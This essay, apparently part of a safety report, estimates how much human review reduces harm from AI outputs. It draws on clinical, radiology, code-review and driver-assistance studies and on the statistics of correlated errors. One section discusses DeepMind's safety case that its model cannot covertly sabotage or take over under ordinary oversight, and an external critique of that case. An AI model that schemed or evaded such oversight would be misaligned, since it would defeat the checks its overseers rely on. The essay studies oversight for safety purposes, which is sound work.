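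Doctors can also give too little weight to AI that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

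This complicates the arguments both for and against credit. The physicians didn't defer to everything the model produced, so automation bias can't fully explain the results. But their independence did not make them better than the model, and a doctor who rejects good advice isn't necessarily good at spotting bad advice. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies question the premise that a person and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. They mention both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, the unjustified rejection of a machine's advice.

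The best result for human review comes from clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction by a factor of roughly 8, close to the factor of 10 that chemical engineers allow for a response to an alarm.

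Several things probably made those errors easier to catch. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reviewer can notice it from the text alone. A clinician may also remember what she said. And if well over half of the notes contain a serious error, reviewers know they need to check carefully. Reviewers lose some of these advantages with a modern language model. Its sentences are fluent even when they are wrong, and it makes fewer mistakes, so reviewers have less to keep them alert.

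### What separates high detection from low

These studies differ most clearly in what the checker could compare the output with. People did best when errors disrupted the text or conflicted with something they remembered. They did much worse when they had to judge a case independently with an answer already in front of them. *For the record* adds that omissions may be especially hard to identify. The cancers that readers missed in Taib and colleagues' study were similar, since the AI had not marked them.

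*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. If this holds in hospitals, doctors will check least carefully when a wrong dose is hardest to recognise.

Experience helps people catch errors, sometimes a lot. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers were nearly three times as likely as novices to correctly call a falsely marked scan unremarkable. But no expert group given wrong advice about images caught as many as two-thirds of the errors, so a hospital can't cut errors tenfold just by assigning the checking to senior staff.

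People might catch more errors if they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, because they would have something to compare it with. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study did this for every video and still caught only 44% of the planted errors. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so we don't know whether the experts would have caught fewer that way. Forming an opinion first also takes time, and a doctor who decides on every prescription before opening the AI's draft saves little time by using it.

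The evidence is better for signals about a particular output than for general warnings. The traffic lights improved physicians' reasoning in a randomised trial, whereas the physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice after 20 hours of training. Dratsch also suggests three measures that his study didn't test: showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

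### The rates side by side

The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people handled correctly, and what the risk reduction factor would be if that share were the detection rate. The studies measured different things, so readers can't use it to rank professions.

| People and task | Source | Wrong outputs shown | Share caught | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, security flaws in AI-written code | *From Preventive to Reactive* | Not planted | 14% of developers caught any | 1.2 |
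| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong mammogram ratings | Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, same task | Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced radiologists, same task | Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | 46% | 1.8 |
| Physicians, replies to patients | PcMED Project | 4 of 18 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Screening readers, cancers the AI missed | Taib and colleagues | 14 of 60 | 39% | 1.6 |
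| Screening readers, false alarms | Taib and colleagues | 14 of 60 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Teaching experts, altered scores | Dong and colleagues | 26 of 120 | 44% | 1.8 |
| Very experienced readers, false aneurysm marks | *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 30 readings | 63% | 2.7 |
| Human review of speech-recognition notes | *For the record* | Errors in 63.6% before review | 88% | 8 |

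In the earlier example, the hospitals needed doctors to catch 75% of the 200 harmful drafts that a guard couldn't block, which would reduce them by a factor of 4. Only the factor for speech-recognition notes is higher. Most of the others are between 1 and 2, which means people missed more than half of the errors.

These rates may underestimate how often people catch errors in some real settings. People in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, and they lack the colleagues and records they would normally consult. Researchers also choose how hard the errors are to detect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, avoided obvious mistakes and used ones that an AI system could plausibly make. A trial with cruder errors would probably produce a higher detection rate.

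The larger worry is that the trials overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use, because so many of the trial outputs were wrong. The share of wrong outputs was 22% in the simulation with patient messages, 47% in Taib and colleagues' study and 50% in the ChatGPT trials. Errors are usually much rarer in practice. Mass General Brigham reports that 7% of replies drafted by GPT-4 would have been unsafe if doctors had sent them unedited. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, 1.47% of which contained something with no basis in the original data.

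Frequent errors give people a reason to be careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI system that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the system less. Participants in a trial may become wary for the same reason, while a doctor who sees hundreds of sound drafts in a row has no such warning. A physician in the patient-message simulation saw four errors in 18 drafts. At the invented hospitals, she would have to read about 800 drafts to see four harmful ones.

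Planted errors are also errors that somebody can find, but in the hypothetical split of the 200 unblocked drafts, the doctors could find only 170 of the errors, even if they redid every task. If they did redo every task and noticed those 170 errors at the 44% rate that the teaching experts achieved under favourable conditions, they would catch about 75. The other 125 would get through, which is two and a half times the agreed limit.

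## Whether people have the time and means to correct the AI

A doctor who notices a wrong dose prevents harm only if she corrects it before the patient gets the drug. To do that, she needs enough time before the harm occurs, enough time to check each draft, the authority to overrule the system, and a safe alternative. Drivers who supervise automated cars may have only seconds before a crash. The doctors at the hypothetical hospitals have more time before a patient is harmed, but they have too many drafts to check.

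### A few seconds on the motorway

Suppose a car is doing 72 mph when a stopped vehicle comes into view 200 metres ahead. If nobody reacts, the car hits it in about six seconds. Hard braking takes roughly 75 metres, so the driver has just under four seconds to notice the vehicle, realise that her car isn't slowing, and brake. An attentive driver can probably stop in time, but one who spends the first two seconds looking at a screen may not, since some braking reactions cited by Ellims and Monkhouse took longer than the time she has left. In a chemical plant, credit for an operator's response depends on the process safety time, and an operator with under ten seconds would be given none. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on reaction time, so AI providers may have to do a similar calculation.

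The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes of this kind from 2024. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for detecting hazards. In San Antonio, the car hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the infotainment system had distracted the Ford driver. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the Ford driver had also received two alerts to pay attention in roughly the last half-minute before the crash. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed two people.

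Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicles. Ford's driver monitoring also missed glances away from the road. Attentive drivers had time to react, at least in the San Antonio crash. The NTSB describes a witness there who saw the stopped Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's alerts also came early enough, but they told the driver to watch the road without identifying the hazard.

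Reuters' *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drivers must supervise. NHTSA was concerned that glare or dust could impair the cameras and that the system might not warn the driver until immediately before a crash. It had reports of nine incidents that might be linked to this, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated warning system might have affected three of them. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA describing further crashes in which the system either missed the problem or gave no alert "with adequate time for the driver to react". A car maker can't claim the credit that a plant gets for an alarm response if the alarm comes too late for the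 driver to respond.

NHTSA has opened an investigation into another driver-assistance system, comma.ai's openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Ford defends BlueCruise by saying that investigators found no defect in it, and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That may be true, but a safety argument also needs to establish how often they pay attention. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019, in which some drivers stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings to take over. Ford told the newspaper that it improved the graphics and warnings before launch and has since found no sign of confusion.

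Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automation may have been engaged, and it claims more than half a billion miles of hands-free travel. To calculate how often drivers fail to take over when they need to (the probability of failure on demand), Ford would also need to know how many times drivers needed to step in to prevent a crash, which crash reports don't show.

### Overruling and stopping

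A driver can always brake or steer, but may have no safe way to do so. The NTSB found that a driver in Philadelphia avoided stopped cars, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, but stopping is clearly not always safe.

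A person can also override the AI and make things worse. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that a driver in Texas told police his self-driving software was on. The NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. The car hit a house at highway speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. A safety case that credits people with correcting the AI should therefore subtract the harm they cause when they intervene wrongly.

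At the hospitals, the doctor can delete a bad draft, but a patient with a serious infection still needs an antibiotic soon, so the doctor needs to be able to write the correct instruction herself or fall back on a standard treatment. Even if she can overrule the system, she has a good reason not to when accepting a draft takes one click but every change requires a written justification or a call to a senior colleague. The hospitals should count the time these steps take as part of correcting an error.

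### Minutes per draft

For work that people review in bulk, the share they can check is:

share checked = (reviewers × minutes each has) / (outputs × minutes per check)

Suppose the hospitals have 40 doctors, each with 20 minutes a day to check drafts, 225 days a year. That makes 180,000 minutes for 100,000 drafts, or 1.8 minutes per draft. The table applies this to the 200 harmful drafts that a guard can't block, divided as before by what it takes to find each error. It assumes that the doctors catch every error their check could reveal.

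| What the doctors do | Minutes per draft | Share of drafts they can check | Errors they catch, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 0.5 | 100% | 40 |
| Also compare it with the record | 2 | 90% | 108 |
| Also redo the task | 6 | 30% | 51 |

Doctors who do the most thorough check catch fewer than half as many errors as those who only compare drafts with the record, because they never get to 70% of the drafts. To catch the 150 errors that the hospitals need caught, doctors would have to redo the task for 60% of drafts and compare the rest with the record. That would take each doctor about 49 minutes a day instead of 20, and they would still have to catch every findable error.

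The share of outputs that people check limits how much credit their error detection can receive. If they check a share *c* of the outputs and errors are spread evenly, the risk reduction factor can't exceed 1 / (1 − *c*), even if they catch every error in the outputs they check. Checking 30% gives a factor of at most about 1.4, and a factor of 10 requires checking at least 90%.

### Time spent editing

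Doctors also spend time editing drafts that aren't dangerous. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied this at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at one health system. They used 144,000 for training and drew their test messages from the rest. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

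Seegmiller and colleagues found that the best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians wanted to write, but only 20% of its own text matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combined the two figures into a single score and estimated that such drafts would reduce editing by about 26%.

Dartmouth's news story about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, centres on a stronger claim, that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. The study didn't time anyone, and Dartmouth leaves measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a co-author and family doctor, thinks editing may take longer if a doctor has to change 75% of a message, and guesses that the share must fall below 30% for a substantial benefit. An estimated 26% reduction leaves about 74% of the editing to do. But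 Burdick reports that physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

The score probably makes the drafts look worse than they are. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated editing fell by only 24%. Competent doctors evidently write different replies to the same patient, so many of the edits would be matters of preference. Other edits matter more. For example, the portal's AI suggested dietary advice for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, and a physician replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

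Evidence from working systems is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% faster with AI drafts, but the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to review. Better drafts may leave staff less to correct. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two models their institution managed would need less editing than those from Epic, a supplier of health-record software. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and occasional concerns about clinical recommendations meant people still had to review the drafts.

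Editing could leave the hospitals' doctors too little time to check drafts for dangerous errors. Only one draft in 200 is harmful, so correcting those takes little time. But if the doctors spend a minute rewording every third draft, they use nearly a fifth of the 180,000 minutes.

### Code review at one company

This problem is more advanced at software companies, because AI has made code much faster to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, up to April 2026.

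The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

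The typical reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If faulty changes were spread evenly, human review could have reduced them by a factor of at most 9 before the target and 3.1 afterwards. If only reviews with comments are counted, the maximum factor fell from 1.6 to 1.3. The true maximum is probably between these two estimates, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

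The share of changes the company had to reverse stayed flat, which is the best evidence that this did no harm. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects and incidents. If quality did hold up, the automated reviewers may be part of the reason. A safety case would have to assess them as a separate safeguard, and couldn't count the errors they catch towards the human detection rate.

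*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside this company, in open-source code for AI research. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of changes from developers who run fleets of AI agents. Those developers already had a lower review rate in early 2024, about 50%, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

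AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. A company that plans reviewers' time using the old average time per change could run short of reviewers even if the number of changes stayed the same.

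### Comparing an AI system with an employee

General-purpose models and agents can work too fast and produce too much for people to check. Google DeepMind's safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company compared the model with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore have to understand its own situation and act covertly as well as the best people can before it could cause severe harm. DeepMind tested the model for these abilities and argued that it fell short.

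This claim is weaker than saying that people would catch every harmful action. Companies operate with imperfect checks on their staff, and the tests gave DeepMind a second argument. DeepMind also listed reasons to doubt its comparison between AI and employees, including that people might trust AI more, economic pressure might weaken the oversight, and AI might act much faster and at greater scale. It still expected the argument to hold in the near future.

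*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* discusses these doubts in its counter-case on human oversight. DeepMind hadn't quantified the risks or explained why they were acceptable. Its description of "default oversight" omitted who reviews the work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene and how they would shut the system down. It also didn't specify how many copies of the model would run at once or on what tasks.

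Without those details, nobody can do the hospitals' calculation. Suppose a manager can just keep up with the work of ten employees. If ten agents replace them, and each produces in a day what an employee produces in 20 working days, she can review only a twentieth of the work. Her oversight may look the same on an organisation chart, but the maximum credit for it falls to a factor of 1.05.

The external reviewers also dispute that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code, with no AI or deception involved. The code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, far too many for anyone to check one by one. Forty-five minutes is long enough to switch something off, though, so oversight of a fast system may depend on whether staff can quickly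 recognise a fault and know what to stop.

In the counter-case, the reviewers convincingly identify what DeepMind's argument lacked, but they don't try to show that harm will occur or measure how well oversight at DeepMind works. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. Their findings are a reason to give this oversight no credit until DeepMind specifies it, at which point some credit might be justified.

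### Checking only the riskiest outputs

Some developers have given up on human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one company, StrongDM, whose instructions to AI agents forbid people to review code. Others want people involved at every step, and a middle position is to have people review only selected concerns. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

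The middle position is a good way to deal with the shortage of time. In the earlier example of confidence values, ignoring the guard, the hospitals could flag the least certain 20% of drafts, which contained 420 of the 500 harmful ones. Redoing the task for those 20,000 drafts would take 120,000 minutes, and the doctors have 180,000. If they caught 90% of the harmful drafts they checked, which is a generous assumption, they would catch 378 of the 500.

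| Which 20,000 drafts the doctors check | Harmful drafts among them | Caught | Get through in total | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 100 | 90 | 410 | 1.2 |
| The least certain | 420 | 378 | 122 | 4.1 |

Ranking the drafts more than triples the factor with the same effort. The hospitals could do better still by considering how bad an error would be, for instance by always checking drafts that involve insulin or blood thinners. The harmful drafts that got through would then tend to be less dangerous.

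But the hospitals can't claim credit for the doctors' checking on the 80,000 drafts outside the sample, even if a doctor signs every draft. Those drafts contain the other 80 harmful errors. More generally, if the sample contains a share *s* of the harmful outputs and people catch a share *d* of those, the overall reduction factor is 1 / (1 − *s* × *d*). With a 90% detection rate, the hospitals could claim a factor of 10 only if the sample contained every harmful draft.

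For the unsampled drafts, the safety case has to rely on the AI system and the ranking method. The doctors miss 42 harmful drafts in the sample, so to stay within the limit of 50, at most eight of the unsampled drafts that get through can be harmful, or one in 10,000. The actual rate is one in 1,000. If a better system reached one in 10,000, the hospitals could show this with 95% confidence only by checking about 30,000 unsampled drafts and finding no harmful ones. At six minutes each, that would take all the checking time the doctors have in a year.

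## Whether the user's misses are independent of the AI's errors

A hospital could test its AI system and its doctors separately, then multiply the AI's error rate by the doctors' miss rate to predict how many harmful instructions get through. The prediction is right only if doctors catch the AI's actual errors as often as they catch errors on average. If the AI mostly goes wrong on cases that doctors also find hard, more errors get through than predicted.

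### Multiplying averages

For any case *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the AI makes an error, and *m*(*x*) the probability that the user misses the error if the AI makes one. The share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is the average of *a* × *m*. Writing E for an average over all cases:

E[*a* × *m*] = E[*a*] × E[*m*] + cov(*a*, *m*)

The first term on the right is the product of the two averages. The second is the covariance of *a* and *m*. It is positive if users miss a larger share of errors on the kinds of case where the AI errs more often, and negative if they miss a smaller share there. Anyone who simply multiplies the averages assumes that the covariance is zero.

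Suppose 90% of the hospitals' drafts are for easy cases and 10% for hard ones. The AI is slightly less accurate overall than in earlier examples, and the AI and the doctors both do worse on the hard cases.

| Cases | Drafts a year | AI error rate | Harmful drafts | Doctors' miss rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 60% | 300 |
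| All | 100,000 | 0.59% | 590 | 15% (average over drafts) | 309 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.59% × 15% = 0.0885%, or about 89 uncaught errors a year. The true rate is 0.309%, about 3.5 times as high, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The doctors miss 52% of the AI's actual errors, so their checking reduces the risk by a factor of 1.9, not the factor of 6.7 calculated from the 15% average.

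A hospital could easily arrive at the 15% figure by planting errors in randomly chosen drafts. About 90% of the planted errors would be in easy cases, but 85% of the AI's own errors are in hard ones.

The doctors' detection rate also depends on which errors the AI makes. If the supplier cut the error rate on easy cases tenfold, the AI would produce 509 harmful drafts instead of 590, but the doctors would still miss about 301. Their detection rate would fall from 48% to 41% even though they checked just as well. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through a similar example for people who use software to help them look for breast cancer. In their illustrative figures, the person and the software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on easy cases lowers this only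 to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make software more reliable through "design diversity". In this approach, separate teams write programs to do the same job, in the hope that the programs will fail independently.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, review a 1986 experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written and ran them all on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that needed two of three versions to be right were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but some of these systems were less reliable than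 some of the single versions.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. They defined the difficulty of an input, θ(*x*), as the probability that a newly written version would fail on it. If two teams really work independently, the probability that both versions fail on a given input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even teams that never communicate will, on average, produce versions that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

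Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs. No version fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use, but each of the other four makes some versions fail. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail about 0.0034% of the time, but they both fail 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the input must be one of the four rare ones that cause failures.

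In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method's programs tend to work on the inputs where the other's fail, the two versions can fail together less often than independence would predict.

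A doctor and an AI system reach their answers by different methods, so the relevant version of the theory is Littlewood and Miller's. In that version, doctors' misses can be either more or less common on the cases the AI gets wrong than on other cases, and only data can show which is true.

### Cancers that are hard for people and software

Some of the best data come from researchers at City University London who studied computer-aided detection in breast screening. The software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, and a person, called a reader, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The City researchers began with data from a British trial of one such program, R2 ImageChecker, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Each reader saw every case once with the software and once without it, at least a week apart. On average, the software made no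 significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy women they recalled.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed the trial. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and found that the software also did much worse on the difficult cancers.

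| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the 44 less skilled readers, without software | 90% | 29% |
| Found by the 6 most skilled readers, without software | 92% | 40% |
| Correctly marked by the software | 82% | 27% |

Cancers were classed as difficult based on the readers' results, so those results necessarily differ between the columns. The software's results were not used to class the cancers, yet they differ almost as much.

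These figures allow a rough estimate of the covariance. Working alone, the 44 less skilled readers miss 25% of all 60 cancers and the software misses 32%. If their misses were independent, a typical reader and the software would both miss 8% of the cancers. Calculating the easier and difficult cancers separately gives 14%. The readers would therefore miss about 45% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 25% of all cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the cancers the software marked correctly (41 in this comparison, 45 elsewhere), so the percentages may be slightly off. The covariance also depends on the mixture of easy and difficult cases, which the trial's organisers chose.

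In this calculation the readers never see the software's output, so the dependence comes entirely from some cases being harder for both. The same is true of two computer programs that don't communicate.

### How the output changes the reader

People who use AI see its output, which can create a second kind of dependence. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found it almost by accident in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They wanted to know how often readers miss cancers that the software has missed, but the British trial contained only about 16 such cancers. So they assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, marking only the wrong areas on 11 and nothing on nine.

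Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the software's marks. They were instructed to look at the films as they normally would before looking at the marks. They found 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using the software in the original trial had found 76%. To test whether harder cases explained the lower rate, Alberdi and colleagues then had 19 other readers examine the same set without the software.

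| Cancers | Found with the software's marks | Found without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The right-hand column shows that cancers the software missed also tended to be harder for readers to find. Readers who never saw the software's marks missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 43% of those it had missed. Readers who did see the marks missed 61% of the cancers the software had missed. The increase from 43% to 61% is an estimate of how much the software's output affected readers.

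The *m*(*x*) in the covariance formula therefore has to be the miss rate of people who are looking at the AI's output. If the hospitals used the miss rate of doctors working alone, they could calculate the covariance correctly and still underestimate how many errors get through.

Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference could come from the readers themselves. But the group with the software is unlikely to have done worse because it was less qualified, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 readers without the software. The researchers also judged six of the cancers to be probably undetectable on a mammogram, based on comments from six experienced readers who reviewed the set. Readers found 61% of the remaining cancers with the software and 73% without it, which is still a significant difference.

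The more serious limit is that the test set was designed to mislead. The readers knew from the trial that the software usually marked cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds of them. Ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer seemed distracting. A reader in an ordinary clinic wouldn't face so many misses in one session, but she also might not notice if the software got worse.

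Taib and colleagues' study supports the City result. It used newer software and made a better comparison, since the same readers examined the same cases with and without the software.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could affect a reader in two ways. She may search an unmarked film less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or she may see something suspicious but take the missing mark as reassurance that it is harmless. Neither response is necessarily careless, because the software placed about two marks on an average case, so an unmarked film was unusual and usually did mean that the woman was healthy. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of what happens.

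The re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues suggests that the software made the most skilled readers miss more of the difficult cancers. With the software, the six most skilled readers found about 26% of these cancers, down 14.5 percentage points from 40%. The 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the trial's average. The size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from only six readers and the researchers chose the dividing line between the groups after looking at the results. But the software had failed to mark 11 of the 15 difficult cancers, and a safety case would rely on skilled readers to find the cancers that the software misses.

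### How the nuclear industry allows for dependence

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem when one person checks another's work. If an operator sets a valve wrongly, the colleague who checks it may make the same mistake, or may barely look because the operator is usually right. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) therefore raises the estimated probability that a second action fails once the first has failed. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook has a chapter on how to do this.

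The analyst starts with *N*, the basic probability that the second person fails when what happened before is ignored. She then chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. The table applies the formulas to a checker who would miss one error in ten if her misses were independent.

| Level of dependence | Probability of failure after an earlier failure | Result for *N* = 0.1 | Risk reduction factor | Factor for a checker with *N* = 0 |
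|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 10 | No limit |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.229 | 4.4 | 7 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every formula has the form *N* + *k*(1 − *N*), where *k* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This treats the first failure as guaranteeing the second a fraction *k* of the time and having no effect otherwise. When *k* is above 0, it limits the credit a checker can receive, however skilled she is. With high dependence (*k* = 1/2), even a checker who never made a mistake of her own would only halve the estimated probability that both failures occur.

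THERP was designed for human actions, so using it for a doctor who checks an AI system is an extrapolation. But a nuclear analyst would worry that the doctor reads the same record that the AI used, works on the same task and has the AI's answer in front of her. In the hospitals' example, the doctors' miss rate rises from 15% on average to 52% on the AI's actual errors, which is between moderate dependence (27%) and high dependence (57.5%), and much closer to high. The estimate for the 44 mammogram readers, a rise from 25% to 45%, is also between moderate and high, even before the software's output influences them.

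The formulas are more useful as a warning against assuming independence than as a way to calculate credit. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* criticises how the values behind them were assigned. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels don't consistently span the range of possible dependence. For example, there is no level between moderate and high, although the factor for this checker falls from 4.4 to 1.8 between them. The formulas also can't represent a checker who does better than usual when the first person has failed, though some people expect this from pairing a person with an AI.

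### Errors of different kinds

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory much safer because AI systems, unlike people, don't get tired, become absorbed in one task or grow used to small departures from the rules. The paper responds to researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models couldn't identify more than 70% of hazards. It calculates that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, the two together miss only 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and spots 50%, the two together miss 15%.

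Both figures come from multiplying the miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0%, if their misses never overlap, to 20%, if the AI misses everything the researcher does. The paper notes that the benefit depends on errors being weakly correlated and on people acting on the AI's output, but it doesn't measure the correlation. It cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is a worthwhile improvement but only by a factor of 1.8.

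There is still a good argument that the user's misses are partly independent of the AI's errors. A doctor who misses an overdose because she has been awake for 20 hours might have missed it in any patient, whether the case was easy or hard. Such lapses add about the same amount to *m*(*x*) in every case, so they raise the average miss rate without adding to the covariance. AI systems also make mistakes on cases that people find simple. For instance, Simhi and colleagues got models to answer wrongly by changing the wording around questions the models normally answered correctly. Attentive doctors should catch many such errors.

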